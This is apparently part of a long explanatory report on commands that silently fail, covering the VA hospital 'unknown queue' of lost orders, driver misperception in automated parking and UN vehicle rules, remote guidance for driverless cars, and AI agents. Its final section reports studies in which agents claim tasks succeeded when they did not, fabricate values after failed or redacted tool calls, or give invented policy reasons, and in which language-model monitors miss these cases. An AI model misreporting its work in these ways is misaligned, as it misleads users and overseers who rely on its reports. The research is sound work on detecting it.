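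## Medical orders that reached no one: the unknown queue in US veterans' hospitals

Most hospital software carries orders that take days or weeks to have an effect, whereas the Therac-25's beam came on soon after the operator's command. A doctor who orders a scan or a follow-up visit relies on someone in another department to receive the order, book a time and see the patient.

On 24 October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, became the first hospital of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch fully to a new electronic health record, supplied by Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. By the end of June 2021, the new system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders without warning the clinicians who signed them. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General, explains where the orders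 went.

### How an order went missing

A clinician ordered a follow-up visit by filling in a form and picking a clinic from a drop-down list. The list included every location in the facility, but the software could deliver the order only if Cerner had linked the chosen location to that type of order.

If the clinician picked an unlinked location, the software accepted the signature and the order appeared to have gone through. But the order went to a list called the unknown queue, and the clinic received nothing. Hospital staff could not open the queue. A Cerner employee had to send them a daily report of its contents, and the staff cancelled and re-entered each order by hand.

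These orders were lost commands because the software accepted them but had no route for them. VA OIG concluded that the queue worked as designed, catching orders that the software could not deliver. When a clinician made the same mistake in VA's old record system, the system alerted them and would not accept a signature on the invalid order.

Of the undelivered orders, 8,531 were for radiology, mostly X-rays, and 2,512 were for other services. VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, argued that the radiology orders should not be counted because patients could walk in for those scans without an appointment. VA OIG counted them because radiology staff had to deal with each one. If Remy was right, the 11,000 figure overstates how many patients went without care, but he accepted that the other 2,512 orders had gone unfilled.

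### The harm to patients

In June 2021, VA clinicians began reviewing 1,286 orders from the queue, entered by 273 clinicians. They found 149 cases of harm, about 12% of the orders they assessed. They rated two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. VA defines harm as minor if it involves no injury and no increase in the length of hospital stay or level of care. The Inspector General did not independently verify these figures.

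Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) gives a total of at least 149 veterans. But the review counted events, and one patient had 29 orders in the queue, so the number of people may be lower.

One of the two cases of major harm involved a homeless veteran in their sixties with depression and possible cognitive impairment. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered another visit in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody booked the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line from a park, reporting a plan to use a razor for self-harm, and was hospitalized. The missed visit would have come two weeks before the call, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the crisis.

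### Why the belief lasted

The MD-88 captain discovered the missed level-off within seconds, when the altimeter passed 5,000 feet. The psychiatrist had no reason to expect anything for four weeks, so until then a lost order could look exactly like a delivered one.

Suppose that 99 orders in 100 reach the clinic, and that the clinic books each one at a random time within four weeks. A doctor who looks after two weeks and finds no booking should still be 98% sure that the order arrived, because half of the delivered orders have no booking yet. On the day before the deadline, the doctor should still be 78% sure. The missing booking becomes strong evidence of a lost order only after the four weeks are over, and by then the doctor has seen many other patients and has no prompt to look. VA OIG gives no total number of orders, so the share that went missing can't be calculated from its figures.

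A pilot who commands a climb can feel the aircraft climb, but a clinician who enters an order relies on schedulers to do the rest and hears nothing more when all goes well. If the order never reaches the schedulers, they have no way to notice that it is missing. The clinician might find out at the patient's next visit, but in the psychiatric case the order was meant to arrange that visit. Another patient, who had uncontrolled diabetes, was referred for treatment and education in March 2021. The patient next saw a primary care provider in April 2022, and the diabetes appointment took place that May, 14 months after the order.

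Patients were in a better position to notice. Four days after the Spokane launch, some asked about radiology services that nobody had scheduled, and a technician reported the problem to Cerner. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders, left over from the move out of the old system. The queue was discovered within a week, but individual orders stayed lost for months. Patients can also give this kind of feedback only if they are able to chase an appointment, and a homeless person with depression may be among the least able to do so.

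### Who had been told

Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue on a user forum since at least 2014, and a Cerner leader told investigators that every customer's system had one. Whether VA knew about the queue before the launch is disputed.

Remy wrote that VA and Cerner had developed the queue together, and cited meeting minutes from January 2020 and a workshop in Kansas City that VA staff attended that year. According to Cerner's documents, a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor told investigators they had not known of it before the launch. VA managers could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval, and a Cerner vice president did not know of any information about the queue that the company had given the VA office running the project. VA OIG found no evidence that VA had received any information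 it could act on.

Someone at VA may well have agreed to a setting with this name in a planning meeting, but that would not have helped a doctor in Spokane. The two sides hardly disagree on this point. According to Remy's own letter, Spokane's users received the emailed notice on 23 September 2021, eleven months after the launch.

Even an earlier notice might not have reached the people who needed it. VA OIG's *Scheduling Challenges Within the New Electronic Health Record May Affect Future Sites* (2024) describes a later correction to patients' contact details. VA announced it on slides 36 and 37 of a 41-slide presentation, and some schedulers, apparently unaware of it, kept checking the details by hand.

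Senior officials learned of the harm in late 2021. Staff described the major case to Remy in November, and in December he forwarded a physician's written complaint about the queue to the project's executive director. In April 2022, the director told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients.

### Repairs and disputed counts

Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the list in September 2021. In February 2022 it added an alert for clinicians who tried to order with an unlinked location, and from March, VA staff could generate their own report of the queue. VA also told hospitals to check the queue daily, with one person responsible and two backups.

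Orders continued to collect there.

| Date | Orders in the queue | Where |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020, average | 1,221 | Spokane |
| 16 May 2022 | 206 | VA sites using the system |
| May 2022, average | 28 | Spokane |
| 23 June 2022 | 522 | Six VA medical centres |
| 23 June 2022 | 5 | Spokane |

On 23 June, the executive director told the Inspector General's staff that the repair work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The staff had counted 522 that morning. The 28 covered only Spokane, so the figures conflict less than they appear to. If both June counts are right, about 517 orders were waiting at the other five centres, which had less practice with the system. Two sites in Oregon had started using it that month.

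The counts also omit how long each order had waited. The queue could have been catching errors as intended if all 522 orders had arrived that morning, but patients were missing care if some had been there for a month. The age of the oldest order would have been a better measure of safety than the total.

In February 2023, VA OIG closed its recommendation to evaluate the queue and its repairs as implemented. It had already closed its other recommendation, to review why Cerner had not informed VA, as not implemented.

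### What later reviews found

Problems with orders and appointments continued elsewhere in the system. Donovan Smith and Butler report in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* that the acting inspector general told Congress in February 2025 that VA had fixed some flaws but still had trouble with schedule changes and missed appointments. By August 2025, VA had recorded 4,601 cases of harm in which the record system as a whole played a role. A VA spokesman said that more than 99% of these had caused no actual harm and were recorded because of instructions to flag every potential issue.

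Donovan Smith and Butler also describe a case in which someone did check. In September 2022, Raymond Sands, a veteran with lung cancer, needed antibiotics. When his wife called VA to ask about them, VA told her they were in the post and gave her a tracking number. The number was for another veteran's parcel, and Sands's medicine was waiting at a nearby VA pharmacy. He got antibiotics 36 hours late, in a private hospital, and died eight days later. VA classed the delay as catastrophic.

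VA resumed its rollout in 2026 and brought the system to 13 more sites, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. In January, the Inspector General counted 32 recommendations on the project that VA had not fully implemented (MeriTalk, *VA Watchdog Flags Ongoing Challenges With EHRM Program*, 2026). By August, VA had only partly met a GAO recommendation to resolve trouble tickets on time (ExecutiveGov, *GAO Urges VA to Implement Remaining EHR Recommendations*, 2026). Slow tickets matter here because the unknown queue first came to light through one. By the end of October, VA's association of physicians and dentists had asked Congress for a pause and independent safety reviews (Graham, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*, 2026). These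 findings don't establish whether orders still collect in the unknown queue.

### Check the queue or notify the clinician?

A daily check doesn't interrupt clinicians, and it works even when the person who signed the order is on leave. Remy reported that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest emphatically opposed removing the queue because they found it useful once they knew how to use it. Without a list like this, an undeliverable order might leave no trace.

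But the check works only if someone is responsible for it. According to Remy, staff once left the backlog unattended for six weeks, and Cerner did not remind them. Monitoring also takes time. Spokane's staff spent an estimated 165 hours on the queue between November 2021 and early May 2022, a little under an hour a day. They had to open each patient's chart to judge how urgent the order was. Meanwhile, the clinician who had signed the order could still believe that the clinic had received it.

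The software can also fail to put an item in a queue. When a clinician's working hours changed, the system was supposed to move the affected appointments to a separate list for rescheduling. Staff at four hospitals filed 28 tickets because appointments never reached that list or vanished from it. In one ticket, staff mentioned that almost 200 of a single clinician's appointments had been lost earlier. VA OIG called the list an unreliable safety net. Some schedulers took screenshots of the appointments beforehand, in case they disappeared.

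VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) examines a death after a similar failure in Columbus, Ohio. A patient with a history of suicide attempts and drug use missed a mental health appointment in 2022. Staff left two voicemails and sent a letter that day, but the missed appointment never reached the rescheduling queue, so schedulers got no prompt to make the further calls that VA required. Checking the queue would not have revealed the error, because the patient was not in it. According to the report, the patient died of an accidental overdose 42 days later, and an employee first reported the fault eight days after the death. The Inspector General concluded that the lack of contact may have contributed to the death.

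An alert at signing corrects the clinician's belief before it can do harm. The clinician still has the chart open, knows what the order was for, and can pick another location in seconds. Alert fatigue seems a weak objection to this alert, because the 1,286 orders that VA reviewed came from 273 clinicians, an average of fewer than five each.

The alert evidently missed some orders, since hundreds were in the queue in May and June 2022, after Cerner had introduced it. It may have covered too little. Remy's letter describes an alert that appears if the "default location" will not produce a valid request, which might leave other choices without a warning. Blocking the signature, as the old system did, would be safer than an alert that a clinician can overlook.

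Notifying the clinician after signing is less dependable. The diabetes patient had a new primary care provider by the next visit, so a late message might have reached someone no longer responsible for the patient. Messages about failed orders therefore need a second recipient, most obviously the person who checks the queue.

Hospitals should first block invalid orders at signing, then use the daily check to catch any that get through. Neither would catch an order that reaches the right clinic but isn't booked, or one that drops out of a queue. To find those, a hospital would have to compare signed orders with booked appointments and follow up any order that is nearly due and has no booking. For the homeless veteran, a comparison three weeks after the psychiatrist's order would have left a week to arrange the visit on time.

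## Refused commands in automated vehicles

A driver may have only a second or two to notice that a car has not carried out a command, whereas a hospital can search for lost orders days later by comparing them with its appointment book. In 2016, engineers from General Motors and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how a driver could misjudge a car that parks itself. They used an extended form of STPA, Leveson and Thomas's hazard analysis method.

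STPA had used the same generic diagram for human and computer controllers. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a separate diagram for people. It divides the driver's mental model into beliefs about the parking system's state (is it on?), its behaviour (will it brake by itself?) and the surroundings (is anything in the way?). It also has separate steps for updating these beliefs from what the driver perceives and for choosing an action. An analyst can use the diagram to ask what the driver might get wrong, why, and whether a driver with correct beliefs could still act dangerously.

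*Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 MIT master's thesis, sets out the method and applies it to automated parking. The method is meant to explain why a dangerous action can seem appropriate to the person taking it. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, also applied it to the Air France 447 accident, looking at how pilots control pitch while recovering from a stall.

### A driver who does not brake

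The analysis works backwards from a dangerous action. In the main example, the car is parking itself, the computer does not react to an obstacle, and the driver does not brake. The driver may think the system is on when it is off, or may know its state but wrongly expect it to brake. The driver may also have missed the obstacle, or seen it without realising it is in the car's path.

A driver may think the system is on when it is off. To explain this mistake, Green and colleagues tell analysts to consider automatic mode changes, earlier commands that the system ignored, and the phase of operation, among other causes. They work through only the automatic mode change, in which the system switches itself off and the driver either doesn't notice or notices without understanding. An ignored command would produce the same false belief if the driver pressed the button, the system refused to start,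 and the driver assumed it was running. A chime that sounds when the system switches itself off would help with an automatic mode change but wouldn't sound after an ignored command, because the system was never on.

The car's movements may not reveal the error either. A steering wheel that turns by itself shows that automatic steering is working, but automatic braking for obstacles looks the same to the driver whether it is on or off until there is an obstacle. Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who knows they don't know whether there is one, because the doubt may prompt a check. A driver who is sure that the button worked lacks the doubt that might lead them to check.

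A driver may know that the system is on, that an obstacle is in the way and that the car hasn't reacted yet, and still not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act. At 5 km/h, the car moves 1.4 metres closer to the obstacle each second.

The team compared four versions of the system, numbered by their level on a standard scale of driving automation. Versions 2a and 2b were two designs at the same level.

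| Level | What the system does | Unsafe driver actions | Unsafe computer actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| 2a | Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| 2b | Steers, brakes, shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| 3 | All of this, and responds to objects and events | 44 | 28 | 72 |

Automation added dangerous actions that the computer could take but removed few of the driver's. Level 3 kept 32 of the driver actions in Level 2b, removed six and introduced 12. These are counts of different kinds of action, some of which an analyst could split or merge, so they do not show that Level 3 parking causes more accidents. They also don't show how many of the actions could follow from a refused command.

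The method fits some driving systems less well. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, object that it places the driver above the automation, like a supervisor in a plant. With lane-keeping assistance, the driver and the car may both be steering at the same time. A driver who is steering to stay in the lane could easily believe that the assistance is helping when it is off, without having given any command since switching it on.

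### From a possible error to a measured one

The parking analysis shows that a driver could believe the system is on after it has refused to start, but not how many drivers do. A related problem with gear selection shows that a car's controls can encourage this kind of error. A "monostable" gear shifter springs back to the same position after each use, whereas a conventional lever lets the driver feel which gear they have selected. Thomas (2018) quotes the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which found that one monostable shifter gave "poor tactile and visual feedback to the driver", making it easier to select the wrong gear. Thomas notes that the Audi A8 had a similar shifter, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out.

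This example concerns gears, not driver assistance, and the regulator described a potential for error but gave no rate. In Johnson and Pritchett's experiment, which provides the closest measurement among the pilot studies, ten of 12 pilots were slow to detect that the aircraft was following a different mode from the one they wanted. Drivers might do better, because a parking car is close to the things it could hit, or worse, because most have had far less training. An experimenter could measure the error directly by having a car refuse some activations without a message and recording how long drivers take to brake or steer for themselves.

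### What UN rules require the car to tell the driver

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that help a driver with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The original version, in force since 22 September 2024, requires a system that suppresses a lane change procedure to make this clear to the driver with "an optical signal in combination with either an acoustic or haptic signal". A haptic signal is one the driver can feel, such as a vibration in the steering wheel.

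The Warsaw crew had no notice of this kind. A driver who is watching the road can still hear or feel the signal. The rule does not require the car to explain the refusal, although the reason may be hard to guess.

One reason an automated car may refuse to change lanes is that it must allow for vehicles beyond the range of its sensors. The car may change lanes only if a vehicle approaching from behind would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind it. If the sensors detect nothing, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond their range, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car travelling at 80 km/h would need sensors that reach about 60 metres behind it, and a car at 60 km/h about 87 metres. If its sensors reach 70 metres, it can change lanes at 80 km/h but must refuse at 60 km/h. A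 driver stuck behind a slow lorry could see an empty lane in the mirror and not know why the car won't move into it.

The direction indicators could add to the confusion. UNECE defines the lane change procedure as starting when the indicators come on, before the car moves sideways. The flashing arrow on the dashboard is therefore a command echo. It shows that a lane change has begun or that the driver has asked for one, but not that the car will complete it. It is less clear whether the rule on suppressed lane changes covers a request that the car rejects before the indicators start.

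The regulation's requirements for a refused activation depend on the reason. If a fault has made the system unavailable and the driver tries to switch it on, the car must give "a notice to the driver about the failure and the unavailability of the system" or of the requested feature. The car does not have to show the fault while the system is off, so the driver may first learn of it from this notice. UNECE Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, makes a similar allowance for emergency steering.

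The system must also refuse to activate if the driver's belt is unfastened, if it cannot monitor the driver's attention, if another required safety system is not working, or if it detects that it is outside its operating limits. When it refuses, the rules on driver information require the car to show whether the system is active or in stand-by. A rule requiring the system to notify the driver immediately when it exceeds its limits may also apply, but it seems to be meant mainly for assistance that is already running. Messages must be timely and unambiguous, but manufacturers can generally choose between visual, audible and tactile signals.

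A driver could easily misread this status because of the regulation's vocabulary. "On" means that the system "has been requested to provide assistance to the driver", and it includes stand-by, in which the system does not steer or control the speed. A system that has refused a request can therefore still be "on". A dashboard that displayed "on" would give a command echo, whereas "active" would be state feedback, because it applies only when the system is providing assistance.

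The dashboard is also a poor place for the only sign of a refusal. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has spent five seconds looking away from the areas that matter for driving, and the regulation does not count the instrument panel as one of those areas. The driver may glance at the panel briefly, but the pilot studies suggest that operators often don't look at a status display or don't take in what it shows.

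Under Regulation 79, a driver can press one button to request both lane keeping and automatic lane changes, but the car turns on only lane keeping if the road does not qualify for automatic lane changes. Under the old rule, the driver had to press the button again after reaching a road that did qualify. *UN R79*, a page on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a proposal to change that rule on the grounds that the second press was confusing and discouraged most drivers from using the function.

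Under the new rule, in force since 17 January 2024 according to GlobalAutoRegs, one press of the button is enough for both functions. The lane-change part of the command stays pending until the car reaches a qualifying road, much like the order to close the bomber's weapons-bay door. Unlike the bomber, the car alerts the driver when the function becomes available, and it changes lanes only after the driver requests it with the indicator. Until the alert, the driver has to remember that the button turned on only one of the two functions.

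The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2024) lists a first series of amendments to Regulation 171 as adopted. It allows the car to start manoeuvres itself and to give fewer reminders to hold the wheel. In 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft second series and sent it on for approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative had reservations, because the extra freedom might make these systems too similar to automated driving. A driver who gives fewer commands has fewer refusals to misread, but may also have less reason to keep track of what the car is doing.

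### Remote staff whose advice the car can reject

When a driverless car meets a confusing road closure, it can ask a person in a remote centre for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about this work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a remote worker's suggestion "only if and when" they can find a safe way to follow it. All the companies described some limit on what the vehicle will accept.

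| Company | When the vehicle may not follow the remote worker | What the company says the worker can see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It cannot find a safe way to act on the suggestion | Not described |
| May Mobility | Road conditions justify rejecting, adjusting or delaying it | Raw data streamed from the vehicle |
| Motional | It detects a safety risk, such as an object in the planned path | Exterior cameras and sensors |
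| Nuro | The input could create a safety risk | Not described |
| Tesla | The connection or the vehicle's condition fails a check before a command | The link carries video, audio and telemetry |
| Waymo | A suggested path is unsafe in current conditions | Not described |
| Zoox | The vehicle decides whether and how to carry out guidance safely | What the vehicle sees, hears and intends to do |

Tesla gives its staff the most direct control. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), if the car's own system grants access. Tesla's letter also lists commands to nudge the car forwards or backwards, lock the doors and reboot its systems. Specially trained Waymo workers have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

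Rejecting some advice makes sense, because the vehicle's information is newer than the worker's. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 250 milliseconds for its workers in the Philippines and 150 for those in the United States. During the 500-millisecond round trip to the Philippines, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h moves 2.5 metres. If the worker takes another five seconds to study the scene and answer, the cyclist moves another 25 metres. Waymo's letter describes a similar case, in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up, the worker proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

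A worker who sees only a stationary car cannot tell a delay like this from a rejection. They may send the advice again, as Harrington's controller did, or start planning a different route around a problem that is about to clear. May Mobility's cars can also adjust a suggestion, so the worker may see the car move and think it is following the original plan. The company's system does guard against very late execution by blocking expired commands, as Leveson recommended.

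Zoox's letter comes closest to describing feedback on the car's decisions. It says that workers can see the actions the car intends to take, so a worker could compare the intended path with the suggested one and tell, before the car moves, whether it has accepted the suggestion. The intended path could still change, for example if someone steps into the road. The letter does not say whether the screen marks a suggestion as rejected or gives a reason.

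None of the seven companies said what the worker sees when a vehicle rejects guidance. The 14 questions did not cover this directly, although one was a request for internal policies, and several companies withheld such details as confidential. When Senator Markey's office (2026) published its report on 31 March, it criticised a "stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance in general. It also argued that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when the vehicle has no safety driver.

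The display matters because the worker may not stay with the vehicle for long. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, and a typical exchange lasts seconds. Waymo writes in its letter that a worker returns to the general pool once they have given advice and the car has proceeded. This suggests that the worker stays if the car doesn't proceed, but Waymo doesn't say so.

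A worker's false belief that a vehicle carried out a command is less likely to cause a collision than a parking driver's false belief, because the vehicle does not depend on the worker to brake. It could still leave a car blocking a lane while the worker assigned to help it thinks the problem is over. Waymo logs every exchange between a worker and a car, and May Mobility logs every proposal its workers make. Companies with such records could probably count how often their vehicles reject advice and measure how long workers take to respond, but none of the seven letters includes either figure.

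## AI agents that report work they were blocked from doing

A person who gives a task to an AI agent often sees only the agent's own account of what it did, whereas a remote worker who advises a driverless car may be able to watch it through its cameras. An agent is a language model that uses programs called tools to look up records, change bookings or run code. When the user gives an instruction, the agent calls a tool, which carries out the call, refuses it or breaks down. The agent then receives the tool's reply and writes a report for the user.

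Two beliefs can go wrong along the way. The agent may wrongly assume that the call worked, and the user may wrongly believe the agent. (An agent's belief here means only the assumption on which its next steps rest.)

| What the tool does | What the agent assumes | What the agent reports | What a trusting user believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the call and returns an error | The call failed | The call failed | The truth |
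| Withholds the data but returns a success code | The call worked | A made-up value | A false result |
| Refuses the call and returns an error | Possibly the truth | Success | A false result |
| Breaks down | The call failed | A policy forbids the request | A false reason |

A false reason for a failure can matter as much as a false result. If a tool was only down for an hour but the user thinks a policy blocked the request, they may ask for permission they already have.

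### How often a claim of success is false

False success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. Advani counted such claims on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Both grade an agent on the final state of the system, not on how confident it sounds.

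On tau2-bench, agents from eight model families handled requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 616 of those failures (36%) the agent claimed success in its last message. That share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

A customer doesn't know which runs failed, and so needs to know how often a claim of success is false. If every successful run ended with such a claim, about 7% of the claims were false. The figure was 11% for the airline, 12% for the shop and 0.4% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani thinks the ability to check may have reduced false claims of success, but with one such company and 15 cases, other differences between the tasks could also explain the lower figure.

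On AppWorld, agents ran errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and could write "success" or "fail" in a database field at the end. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success", and excluded runs that ended without a status. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). That percentage is a share of failed runs, not of all "success" claims. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

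The clearest sign of false success on AppWorld was that the agent read data but changed nothing. For example, it might list a user's payments several times and then write "success". The command in such a run failed at the first of the five stages because the agent never sent it, so a better refusal message from the tool would have made no difference. Advani did not separately count the false successes that followed a refused call.

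Newer models may instead report less progress than they have made. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on tau2-bench's telecoms tasks label each message to the customer with the task's current stage. While work was under way, GPT-5.5 labelled at most 11.5% of its messages correctly, and when it was wrong it usually named a stage that was already over. GPT-6 Astra labelled every message correctly during the work, once the researchers had removed some formatting that their program couldn't read. After the task was finished, it was right only 48% of the time, and when it was wrong it always named an earlier stage. A user who trusts such a report may wait for work that is already done, which is usually less harmful than believing that unfinished work is done.

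Premature claims still occurred. In one run, a GPT model declared a task complete after measuring a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. The surrounding program accepted the declaration and stopped. Many agent frameworks (the software that runs the model in a loop) let the model's reports influence when to stop. Wang and colleagues advise against relying on those reports alone.

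### Why language-model judges missed it

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani scored five such judges on how well they separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench with any of the prompts, even when given the full task specification.

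The judges rated runs with confident completion language as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened in the database. AppWorld runs had no closing messages, so the judges treated long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of finished work. When the judges were told that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change, the score of one judge, GPT-4o, rose from 0.39 to 0.54, while that of another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell to 0.27.

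Advani got better results from a much simpler program, a statistical classifier trained on labelled runs. It used the frequency of words and word pairs on tau2-bench and of tool calls on AppWorld. On tasks outside its training data, it scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flags were false alarms. Out of 1,000 claims of success, of which about 70 are false, a person would therefore review 100 and find 50 of the false ones. The other 20 would be among the 900 unreviewed claims, so about 2% of those would be false.

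The classifier learned what false successes tend to look like, without checking the database. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the system's state directly where an error would be serious.

### Failures that look like answers

Other studies made tools fail on purpose. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced the model to call the tool and made all of the tool's replies unusable. They counted the responses in which the model either stated a value the tool had not supplied or declined to answer for an invented reason, such as a policy.

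Most of the tests used the model gemini-2.5-flash. It gave such a response in 10% of cases with a neutral prompt, 14% with a typical business prompt and 25% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular agent framework. The last figure comes from a slightly different procedure. The content of the reply mattered much more than the prompt. These are the results for the business prompt:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
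|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0% |
| Data cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Data without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by a redaction mark | 45.3% |

Every reply except the errors in the first row carried the status "ok". The overall rate of 14% therefore depends on the mix of failures the researchers chose, and agents might make almost no false reports with a tool that always marked its failures.

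The redacted values come closest to a silent refusal, because a permission rule withholds the value while the status indicates success. Probably fewer than 45% of users would be misled, because Sethi and colleagues also counted responses that passed on the redaction mark as if it were the answer, and most people would notice that an account balance isn't a number.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested four models with 12 simulated tools that failed silently, returning the usual success code with empty, null or malformed data. The agents fabricated results in 56.6% of valid responses, compared with an average of about 19% across the silent failures in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues. The experiments used different models and prompts, so neither figure works as a general rate, but both studies show agents treating a reply as data because it arrived in the usual form.

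Singh found only one invented reason in 396 runs, although such reasons became more common when the agent's instructions contained safety vocabulary. They are also easy to overcount. Sethi and colleagues had a person check ten refusals that a language-model judge had marked as unfaithful, all on questions outside the tool's intended scope. The person confirmed none of them as unfaithful, because the agent had correctly explained that the tool did not offer the information.

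The same researchers then added one instruction to the business prompt, requiring the model to write a line before answering that said whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 questions, 92 improved and one got worse. When the prompt told the model to verify the reply but didn't require the status line, the rate was 6.5%. The researchers conclude that a model needs a permitted alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

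The instruction helped less in other companies' prompts. With CrewAI's, the rate fell from 28% to 6% on the topics the researchers had held back for testing. The status line was still a useful warning. When the model wrote FAILED, its report was honest more than 99% of the time, and when it left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half of cases. Since every tool in the experiment failed, the results don't show how often the model would write FAILED after a call that had worked. Users who saw too many of these false warnings might start to ignore the line.

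### Refused calls and broken tools

A call blocked by a permission rule and a broken tool need different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment tested. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested both and reported them separately. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a small web server, and made one tool fail during each of 2,100 runs. They then compared each final answer with the correct one. In the table, an honest failure is a run where the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

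| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of runs without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: no permission for the file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Refused: login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Broken: database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |
| Broken: program ended with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Broken: item not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
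| Broken: network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Broken: timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Broken: malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Broken: only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |

The agents rarely got past a missing permission, but they usually reported it. They fabricated most often when a tool returned part of the data as if it were complete. One agent received half the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. When the researchers changed only the tool's reply and kept the underlying fault the same, agents fabricated after 35% of misleading partial replies and 16% of open denials.

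An explicit refusal therefore helps, but the agents still invented an answer about one time in seven. This is harder to excuse than the error with partial data, because the agents had been told that access was denied. A short instruction never to invent values cut fabrication after a missing permission from 15% to 6%. The instruction didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents didn't know that anything was missing.

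Both this experiment and the one by Sethi and colleagues graded the information that agents reported. Neither tested the closest parallel to a machine silently refusing a command, in which a user orders a change, a rule blocks it but returns a success code, and the agent reports that the change was made. The results for redacted values suggest that agents would often make this false report, but they don't provide a rate for blocked refunds or deletions.

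Findings seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes an agent less likely to fabricate results. Advani's worst performer on tau2-bench was a reasoning model, which wrote long arguments for why the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had. But when Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17% to 26%. Their evidence is stronger because they compared the same models with and without reasoning, while Advani compared models that differ in many ways. Reasoning probably helps when the agent uses it to examine the reply to its command.

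### A monitor that reads the same data

Kaynar and colleagues also tried a second language model as a monitor. Once an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the main values appeared in any tool's output and recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. The monitor then judged only whether the agent had answered the task's question. If an answer failed a check, it went back to the agent for one revision.

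Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The chance that a definite answer after a tool fault is fabricated therefore falls from about 28% to 16%. The monitor called the second model an average of 6.4 times per run, and the agent took an average of 11 steps.

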